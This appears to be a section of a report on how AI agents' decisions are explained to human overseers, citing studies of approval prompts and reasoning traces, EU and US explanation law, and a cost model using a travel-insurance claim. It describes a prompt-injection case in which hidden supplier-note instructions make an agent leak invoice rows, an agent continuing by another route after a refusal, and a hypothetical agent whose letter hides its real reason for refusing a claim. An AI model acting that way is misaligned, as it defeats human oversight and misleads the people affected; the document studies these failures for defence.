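People using the specification also went back to the full record more often and took longer, so the extra effort may explain part of its success. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Each design was also tested with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The percentages for wrong answers are based on 23 judgements per design, of which 15 were correct for the specification and 9 for the flowchart.

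For the third study, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshot in the full record. They marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48). The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from people accepting more of the right answers.

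Confidence in those mistaken acceptances rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The estimate is imprecise, but the design is a likely reason for the rise. The researchers wrote the requirements by hand but ticked them off according to the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and could not tell whether the agent had searched widely enough, but a list of ticks can make a partial check feel complete. With either display, participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy.

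Programmers make similar mistakes when an agent's code passes its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, even though they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

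The programmers often ran the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Evidence for a finished result should therefore include what nobody has tested. A message such as "All checks passed; refunds not tested" would have pointed the programmers to the defect.

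### Too little and too much explanation

Three earlier experiments shaped the common advice to explain a moderate amount. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied students in an online course who graded each other's work, with software that adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of the adjustment. That gain in trust disappeared among students who received still more information, including their original grades. The amount of explanation did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected.

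In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how completely and how accurately explanations described a music recommender. Completeness helped people understand the system more than accuracy did. But very inaccurate simplifications took more mental effort and reduced people's trust in the explanations, so shortening an explanation does not always make it easier to follow.

Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker tested software that rated the mood of people's writing. Users expected to prefer a version that gave feedback word by word but changed their minds after trying it, apparently because the detail distracted them. The researchers recommended progressive disclosure, starting with simple feedback that might hide some of the system's errors while users learned how it worked. That is reasonable for a mood rating, but a handler about to approve a payment needs to see possible errors first.

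Unlike the other three experiments, the one in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked people to stop a harmful action. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

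Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the approval prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
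| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the user's restriction next to a plain statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting events. It showed no facts beyond those in the log, and people decided about five seconds faster. Harmful approvals fell by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

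This changes the older advice in two ways. More information made people more suspicious, and their decisions improved, so a loss of trust like the one Kizilcec measured is not necessarily a problem. How a prompt arranges its facts may also matter, not just how many it contains. However, the volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were harmful. A handler who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably read less carefully.

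### Progressive disclosure on the insurance claim

For the hotel claim, the layers could look like this, with the shortest account first.

| Layer | What the handler sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation | "Pay €140 under clause 7. Not confirmed: whether the airline has paid for the room." |
| 2. Requirements | Airline cancelled the flight: met. Wait over twelve hours: met (14 hours 35 minutes). Cost under €200: met. No refund from anyone else: unknown |
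| 3. Evidence | The clause, the receipt and the airline record, each opened at the relevant line |
| 4. Action log | Three tool calls, with inputs, results and times |
| 5. Reasoning summary | How the agent chose clause 7, including its false start |

The handler reads the first layer in a few seconds and learns that one fact is missing. The second layer shows that the refund is the only gap. The handler compares the date and amount with the receipt in the third layer, then asks the traveller whether the airline has paid the refund. If she says no, the handler approves the claim without opening the last two layers, which are for claims that look odd, such as one with a receipt for a different night.

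The software should mark a requirement as met only after comparing it with the document. If it copies the agent's own claim, the handler gets misleading green ticks like those in the third Magentic-UI study. The software should also distinguish "unknown" from "met" in words, because the handler can easily mistake a blank space or a grey icon for approval.

This arrangement has a weakness, because people seldom open the lower layers. In the second Magentic-UI study, only half of the participants used the full record, even though their task was to find errors. They turned to it 14 times in 105 judgements. Someone working through a day's claims would probably open it less. Anything that could change the decision therefore belongs in the first layer, even if that makes the layer longer. A display that opened with "Pay €140" and kept the unconfirmed refund in the second layer would be tidier,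 but users might miss the refund.

### When approval becomes a habit

When an agent asks for approval, it stops until someone answers, but people can answer without reading the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, which a 2026 paper gives as an example of the least informative kind of prompt.

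Some users stop answering permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. Another common complaint, in 31 reports, was that the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

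Others keep approving but look less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code. Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain the pattern best, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved.

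Software that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. For example, an agent might stop asking about hotel refunds because a handler had approved fifty in a row, when the handler was approving them out of fatigue. Refusing a request may also fail to stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent carried on by another route.

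Approving a whole plan once means fewer interruptions, but it relies on people noticing flaws in plausible plans, which He and colleagues found they seldom do. Asking for approval less often, but with fuller prompts, is a better compromise. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a handler would spend about 27 minutes a day on 100 short prompts, or about 55 minutes on 100 prompts arranged around consequences. Halving the number of requests would offset the extra time, provided the insurer drops those with the least at stake.

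An occasional obvious mistake by the agent may not keep an insurer's handlers alert for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people. If it holds more widely, one correctly processed claim could be enough to make handlers less careful again. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes users in this position as "liability sponges", expected to act as the safety mechanism without the authority or resources to supervise the agent. A handler with a minute per claim and no way to contact the airline would fit that description, however good the display is.

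## What people affected by a decision, auditors and regulators are entitled to see

Unlike the handler, who has a display, the traveller gets only a letter. Suppose the insurer refuses her hotel claim because the airline's record shows a free seat at 05:10, ten and a half hours after her cancelled 18:40 flight. In a useful letter, the insurer would quote the twelve-hour condition in clause 7, give the time of that seat, and tell her where to send evidence if the airline told her the flight was full. She could do little with "your claim does not meet our policy terms", and only slightly more with several pages of reasoning trace.

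An auditor checking whether the insurer applies the twelve-hour condition to everyone needs the log entries behind thousands of such letters, in a form that lets them recalculate each delay. The auditor may find odd cases by reading traces, but traces cannot replace the log entries.

### What counts as an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make them in some cases, for example when a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

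The leading case on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

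An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An organisation must provide this explanation even when its system is complex, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

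The case concerned a credit score and not a language model, but by the same logic a reasoning trace would fail as an explanation even if it were perfectly faithful, because several pages of working are not concise. An insurer that sent the traveller the whole trace could disclose far more than the law requires and still not comply.

The Court suggested that an explanation might work if it told the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the hotel claim, that could be one sentence: "We would have paid if the next available seat had left after 06:40." The traveller can compare this with her messages from the airline.

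These rights depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. The insurer's decisions may count as solely automated even though a handler approves or rejects each recommendation. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. European data protection authorities also say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. If the insurer's log showed that handlers had overturned 2 of the last 5,000 recommendations, the traveller would have a good argument that the agent was making the decisions.

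### Trade secrets and unreadable traces

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK more because the details were a trade secret. The Court ruled that an organisation that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests case by case.

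This partly answers the Austrian court's worry that an organisation could give a false explanation and nobody would be able to tell. The person receives a short account they can contest, and an authority can check that account against confidential material.

An insurer that rents its model may hold the reasoning only in encrypted form, and so have nothing readable to hand over. The authority could go to the AI company instead. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority demand all the information it needs from a "processor", a firm that handles data on another's behalf, as well as from the organisation responsible for the decision. But this would help little if the AI company had already deleted the reasoning.

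A trace may also contain personal data about the traveller. The Court treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated as something CK could ask to see. By the same logic, a sentence such as "the claimant's English is poor, so the receipt may be forged" is arguably data about the traveller. She could request it under the general right of access, though that would not give her an explanation of the decision.

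### The AI Act and its new dates

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for Annex III uses |
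|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output, with instructions that cover accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, logs kept for at least six months, notice to people subject to AI-assisted decisions | 2 December 2027 |
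| 86 | Deployer | An explanation, on request, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, which were due to apply from August 2026. For AI in Annex I products, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

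The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. A refused customer could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that Parliament and the Council chose not to delay the right. The text supports both arguments. Enforcement may be slow in any case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision.

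Under the amended Article 111, the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent might soon lose this exemption, because companies often replace the underlying model. A customer's right to an explanation could therefore depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

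Article 86 is useful mainly where a person makes the final decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it still applies when a person signs off on the decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical impact. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. The article itself requires only "clear and meaningful explanations", so a court would have to read that requirement into it, as the Court of Justice did with the GDPR.

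The traveller probably gains nothing from Article 86, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not travel claims. This is so even if the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for emergency surgery abroad, which shows that a list of uses can leave out decisions that may do serious harm.

### Records that an auditor can check

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events". An action log fits that description well, but it is less clear that a reasoning trace does.

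Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. A readable trace on an AI company's server is probably outside the deployer's control. Six months may also be too short, because a customer may complain later than that, and the auditor would then have a letter but no log to compare it with. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

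Ordinary logs may not show whether human oversight worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. For the hotel claim, a log might show that the handler approved a refusal at 14:03. An auditor would learn more if it also showed that the handler had opened the airline record, or had approved the refusal four seconds after the recommendation appeared.

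Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness is hard to audit, and companies may offer paperwork instead. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It recommends that companies name the reviewer and document their authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An auditor could also check how often handlers rejected wrong recommendations.

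### Specific reasons in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR right, but lenders have long had to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The interpretation also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

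The duty covers refusals by both people and software, so a lender can't avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" may be enough. The sentence the Court of Justice suggested would also tell the applicant how much longer they needed to have worked.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in 2026, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance claims. A person can ask for information about the technology's logic and the outcome in their case, though the business may withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Human review exempts a decision only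 if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

In May 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, a lower threshold than California's, so it can apply when a person approves an AI recommendation.

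Under Colorado law, an organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to provide a notice describing, in plain language, the role automated decision-making technology played, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can correct factual errors in their data and request meaningful human review. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision itself and offer a simple way to ask for more information. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying what these notices must contain, so organisations may have little time to prepare.

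| Law | Does it still apply if a person approves the AI's recommendation? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Only if the approval is a formality or the person draws strongly on the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure |
| Regulation B | Yes, for credit |
| California | Only if the review falls short of genuine human involvement |
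| Colorado | Yes, if the AI materially influenced the decision |

### What model developers report to the AI Office

Neither the traveller nor the insurer can find out whether a model's traces are becoming less informative, but a regulator can ask the developer. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Researchers who warned that year that monitorability was fragile had asked developers to measure and report it. Constantin writes that the code has its signatories report this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

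Signatories to the code submit a safety report for each of their most capable models, describing the risks they assessed and the safeguards they applied. The code mentions transparency into the chain of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard, but it sets no test or minimum score for it, so two developers could report it in ways that nobody can compare.

The AI Office would learn more if it asked every developer for the same few figures on each new model, such as how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out steps and how often it follows instructions about what its traces should contain. OpenAI published both for GPT-6 Astra. By comparing these figures across successive models, the office could judge whether auditors can still expect to learn anything from traces, though it could not use them to explain any individual decision.

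### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems in general, including robots and vehicles. It sets separate levels for five groups who need information about a system: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The levels run from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, and an assessor can test whether a system reaches a given level.

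For users, level 1 is essentially a manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask why the system just did something. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5, it explains itself continuously and adapts to their needs. For investigators, the levels are about recording what the system received and did, so a system can score high for one group and low for the other. The insurance agent might reach level 3 for its handlers, because it answers their questions, but level 0 for investigators if the insurer keeps no log.

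A higher level does not always lead to better decisions. Level 5 for users could resemble the wordy running commentary that participants in the Magentic-UI study found hard to use. The standard also leaves others to decide which level a particular system needs. Its main strength is that it makes an organisation state what each group will get, instead of calling the whole system transparent.

The standard defines transparency more strictly than its levels for users suggest. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it. A language model can easily meet level 3 by giving a fluent answer to "why did you do that?", but the answer may contain no information about what caused the behaviour.

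### Whether an unfaithful explanation can satisfy the law

Suppose the insurer lets the agent decide small claims alone. The agent refuses the traveller's claim, and a model writes a clear letter that cites the twelve-hour condition. But the agent refused because her English was poor, and it would have paid a fluent traveller with the same documents. The experiments with planted hints suggest that this could happen without anyone at the insurer intending it.

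A letter that relies on a model's inaccurate account of a decision does not satisfy the wording of the law. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". Where Dun & Bradstreet's account differed from its real assessment, the Court required the agency to explain how it had reached the real result. Regulation B's interpretation likewise requires a lender to describe the factors it actually considered. Neither makes an exception for an organisation that sincerely believes its model's account.

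The best argument on the other side is that the law has always accepted reasons from people whose minds nobody can inspect. A human handler may reject a claim because he dislikes the traveller's tone but cite clause 7, and a judge will normally look at the clause. This argument is fairly strong for insurance, because the policy determines what the insurer owes. The traveller is not owed the money if the next available seat left after ten and a half hours, whatever the agent's real reason for refusing, and she can prove the letter wrong if the seat left later.

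The argument is much weaker for a loan, because the applicant has no contractual right to one. If the letter blames a short employment history when the real cause was her postcode, she may spend a year in the same job and then be refused again. Even in the insurance case, the claimant could never discover from her own letter that the insurer pays fluent travellers whose claims are no better than hers.

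The letter should state the factors that determined the outcome and omit none of them, but the law does not require a full account of the model's computation. An organisation can investigate whether the stated factors are correct and whether any are missing without relying on what the model writes about itself.

For rules like clause 7, the simplest method is to have ordinary software make the decision instead of the model. The agent can extract the two times, and the software can compare the difference between them with twelve hours. Citing the rule in the letter is then truthful, because the software applied it. The agent may still misread a time, but the traveller will see the wrong time in the letter and can correct it.

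Where the decision requires judgement, the insurer can rerun the claim with one fact changed. Suppose the agent recommended refusal in all 20 runs with the original facts, but recommends payment in 19 of 20 when the next seat is moved from 05:10 to 07:00. The delay matters, and the insurer is right to cite it in the letter. The insurer then restores the original time and rewrites the traveller's message in fluent English. If the agent now recommends payment in 6 of 20 runs, the wording of the message also affects the result, and the letter omits this. These tests cover only the influences that somebody thinks to try, but they provide evidence for the kind of statement the Court suggested, which explains how different data would have changed the outcome.

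The faithfulness of the agent's account matters much less if a human handler reads the clause and the airline record and refuses the claim on that basis, because the letter then gives the handler's own reason. But if the handler approved the agent's refusal in four seconds, the reason in the letter is still the agent's.

An auditor can check a random sample of letters against the logs. If 3% of letters state a fact that the log contradicts, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This check will not reveal a hidden influence such as the traveller's English, because every fact in that letter is true. To detect that, the auditor has to rerun claims on the same model with the same instructions, and AI companies retire old models. An insurer that expects to defend its refusals should run these tests while the model is still available and keep the results with the log.

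## How the stakes of a task change how much should be shown

The travel insurer's agent might assess both a €20 taxi receipt and a €50,000 hospital bill. The claims handler should presumably see more for the hospital bill, but "more" could mean a longer reasoning trace, another document to check or a pause before payment, and these have different effects. Some kinds of detail make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and accepting one does the most damage when the stakes are high.

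### Five parts of criticality

How critical a task is depends on how much harm an error could do, whether that harm can be reversed, and how likely the reader is to catch the error in time. That likelihood depends on how long the reader has and how easy the result is to check. To decide what to show, the insurer also needs to know how often the agent is wrong.

The amount of a claim is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong decision could do. The traveller could die if the agent wrongly refuses a €50,000 operation, whereas the insurer would lose at most that amount if the agent wrongly approved it.

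A large loss can shrink if the mistake is reversible. An insurer that gets back 90% of the money it wrongly pays to hospitals loses about €5,000 on a mistaken €50,000 payment, plus the cost of recovering the rest. If it wrongly refuses a hotel claim, it can pay late and apologise, but it can't make up for refusing to cover an operation that the traveller needed last week.

An agent is more likely to misjudge some claims than others. It might misjudge 1% of claims with printed receipts and 15% of those with handwritten hospital notes in a foreign language, a difference that an average error rate of 3% would not show.

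A handler can read more in an hour than in a minute, but delaying an urgent claim by an hour may do harm.

An agent's work often gets harder to check as the stakes rise. Anyone can compare a hotel receipt with clause 7, but it takes a doctor to judge whether an operation was medically necessary. Showing the handler several more pages of the agent's reasoning won't give them that expertise.

### Two schemes for matching explanations to the task

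The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The guidance dates from May 2020 and is under review following a 2025 change in British data law. Its chapter *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affect which explanation people need: the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience.

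The guidance uses these factors more to choose which kinds of explanation to give than to decide how much to explain. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision, while others cover who is responsible, what data the system used, whether it treats people fairly, how safe and accurate it is, and what the decision will mean for the person. The ICO suggests that explanations of fairness, safety and consequences are often important for high-impact decisions. It favours explanations of consequences and safety for urgent ones. A traveller waiting for surgery would first want to know whether the hospital will go ahead and whom to call, and could read the reasons later.

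The type of data behind a decision, as well as the stakes, affects what people need explained. If the decision rests on behaviour they can change, such as spending habits, the reasons help them get a different result next time, whereas with genetic data they may care more about what the result means for them. The ICO recommends judging impact case by case.

The second scheme, from 2026, is for people who design agents. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, Victor Yocco, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow, sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. An agent can rename a file and just log the change, but before it deletes a server, it should stop, say what it intends to do and get permission. Yocco reserves such pauses for serious actions that nobody can undo, because people who get too many alerts stop reading them.

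Yocco describes a trading agent that carries out a $5 trade and a $50,000 trade without explaining either. For trades above a set amount, Yocco would have the agent pause and show the factors behind the trade. Another example is an insurer, given the invented name Meridian, whose agent produced more than 50 log events per accident claim. The designers hid technical events, such as a check on a server, and showed events that affected the payout, such as a comparison of the repair estimate with the car's value.

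| Part of criticality | ICO and Turing guidance | Yocco's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | The impact factor | One side of the matrix |
| Reversibility | No separate factor, though the data factor asks whether the person can change a future result | The other side of the matrix |
| Likelihood of error | Covered by explanations of safety and performance | Designers first look for steps where the agent estimates or guesses |
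| Time available | The urgency factor | Not in the matrix |
| Ease of checking | Partly, through the audience's expertise | Not in the matrix |

The ICO's scheme is mainly for people affected by a decision, while Yocco's is for the person using the agent. Yocco's is easier to apply, but its own examples show that "reversible" can be hard to judge. It lists sending a draft to a client as reversible and archiving an email as irreversible, when most people would say the opposite.

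Neither scheme accounts for whether the explanation helps anyone catch an error. Yocco reports that Meridian's new progress messages restored users' confidence, although the agent was no faster and, as far as the account shows, no more accurate. That helps a customer who worries that nobody has read the police report, but a handler approving a €50,000 payment benefits from more confidence only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

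Busy professionals may miss an agent's live messages. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco describes insurance underwriters who produce fifty quotes a day and switch to another task while the agent works. If they expect a premium of $500 to $600 and get $550, they accept it. If they get $900, they want to know why, but the explanation has disappeared with the progress bar, so they redo the quote by hand. Yocco therefore recommends a lasting record. This would help explain the surprising $900, but an underwriter would have no reason to check it if the agent returned $550 and that was wrong.

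### When extra detail is worth its cost

A simple rule can combine the parts of criticality, but only as an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured all its terms for a single task.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's recommendation is wrong and *L* the loss if the handler accepts a wrong one. Without the extra detail, the handler catches a share *k*<sub>0</sub> of the errors, so the expected loss per claim is *p*(1 − *k*<sub>0</sub>)*L*. With the detail, the share is *k*<sub>1</sub> and the expected loss is *p*(1 − *k*<sub>1</sub>)*L*. The detail therefore reduces the expected loss per claim by *p*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>0</sub>)*L*.

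Against this, the handler spends time reading, at a cost *c*. The detail may also make the handler reject more good recommendations. If that share rises from *f*<sub>0</sub> to *f*<sub>1</sub>, and each such rejection costs *R*, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)(*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>)*R*. The detail is worth showing when

*p*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>0</sub>)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)(*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>)*R*

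*L* reflects both the size of the harm and how reversible it is. Time affects *c*, which should include any harm from delay. Ease of checking affects both *c* and *k*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer's agent is wrong on 5% of claims. An extra page of evidence takes a claims handler six minutes to read, at €30 an hour, and raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%. It also makes handlers reject 4% more of the good recommendations, and each of those rejections costs €50 because a colleague has to review the claim. The insurer cannot recover money it has wrongly paid.

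| | €20 claim | €50,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching more errors (5% × 20% × the claim) | €0.20 | €500.00 |
| Cost of reading | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| Cost of rejecting good recommendations (95% × 4% × €50) | €1.90 | €1.90 |
| Net result | €4.70 lost | €495.10 gained |

With these figures, the page saves more than it costs on claims above €490. For the €50,000 claim, that conclusion would hold even if the assumptions changed considerably. It would reverse only if delaying a good recommendation cost more than about €13,000, which is possible if the hospital postpones an operation while it waits.

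The result changes if the detail makes handlers catch fewer errors. Suppose the insurer replaces the page of evidence with a short, fluent argument for the agent's recommendation, which takes almost no time to read. Handlers catch 45% of errors instead of 50%, but they reject 4% fewer of the good recommendations. The insurer saves €1.90 in unnecessary reviews on every claim. The extra undetected errors cost it 5% × 5% of the claim, which is 5 cents on the €20 claim and €125 on the €50,000 claim.

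The argument is therefore worth showing on claims below €760 and harmful above that. An insurer that tested it on small claims would see faster work and fewer pointless reviews, and might reasonably decide to use it on all claims. Higher stakes increase both the value of good evidence and the danger of persuasive text, so showing more detail on high-stakes tasks is safe only if someone has checked which of the two the detail is.

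It is hard to guess whether *k*<sub>1</sub> is larger or smaller than *k*<sub>0</sub>. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people rejected about as many wrong answers when they saw the full trace as when they saw only the answer, and somewhat fewer when they saw a one-sided argument.

### Experiments with operators of uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers began studying this question before people used language models. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. The model divides what an agent can show into three levels, each adding to the one before.

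| Level | What the agent shows | Equivalent for the hotel claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and proposed action | "Pay €140 under clause 7" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal | "The delay was over twelve hours and the cost is under the limit" |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | "We will overpay if the airline has already refunded the room. Not checked" |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the transparency levels on people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with help from an agent that was sometimes wrong. According to the National Academies committee, showing the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice by 12%. Also showing its uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by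 another 14%. Participants trusted the agent more at higher levels and did not report a higher workload.

This is about the best result anyone has reported for showing an agent's reasoning, because people became better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The pattern makes sense, since readers can use the agent's reasons to see why it may be right and its specific uncertainties to see where it may be wrong. But showing uncertainty has not always helped. The committee also cites studies in which it left trust unchanged or, in one case, increased workload. A confidence figure alone may be less useful than a statement of what the agent is unsure about. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy.

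Later work broadly supports the benefits but is less encouraging about errors. Reviews associate more transparency with more accurate use of automated advice, without slower decisions or a higher workload. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* likewise found effects on awareness and performance, but not on workload, among people supervising automatic collision avoidance. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, and that in others people used the advice less accurately because they became too inclined to agree with it.

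Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, examined the two kinds of accuracy separately. Students chose which of two vehicles to send on a mission, based on speed, fuel, the risk of discovery, and conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended one and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. Participants could spot these mistakes in the detailed display, but only by comparing it with the map.

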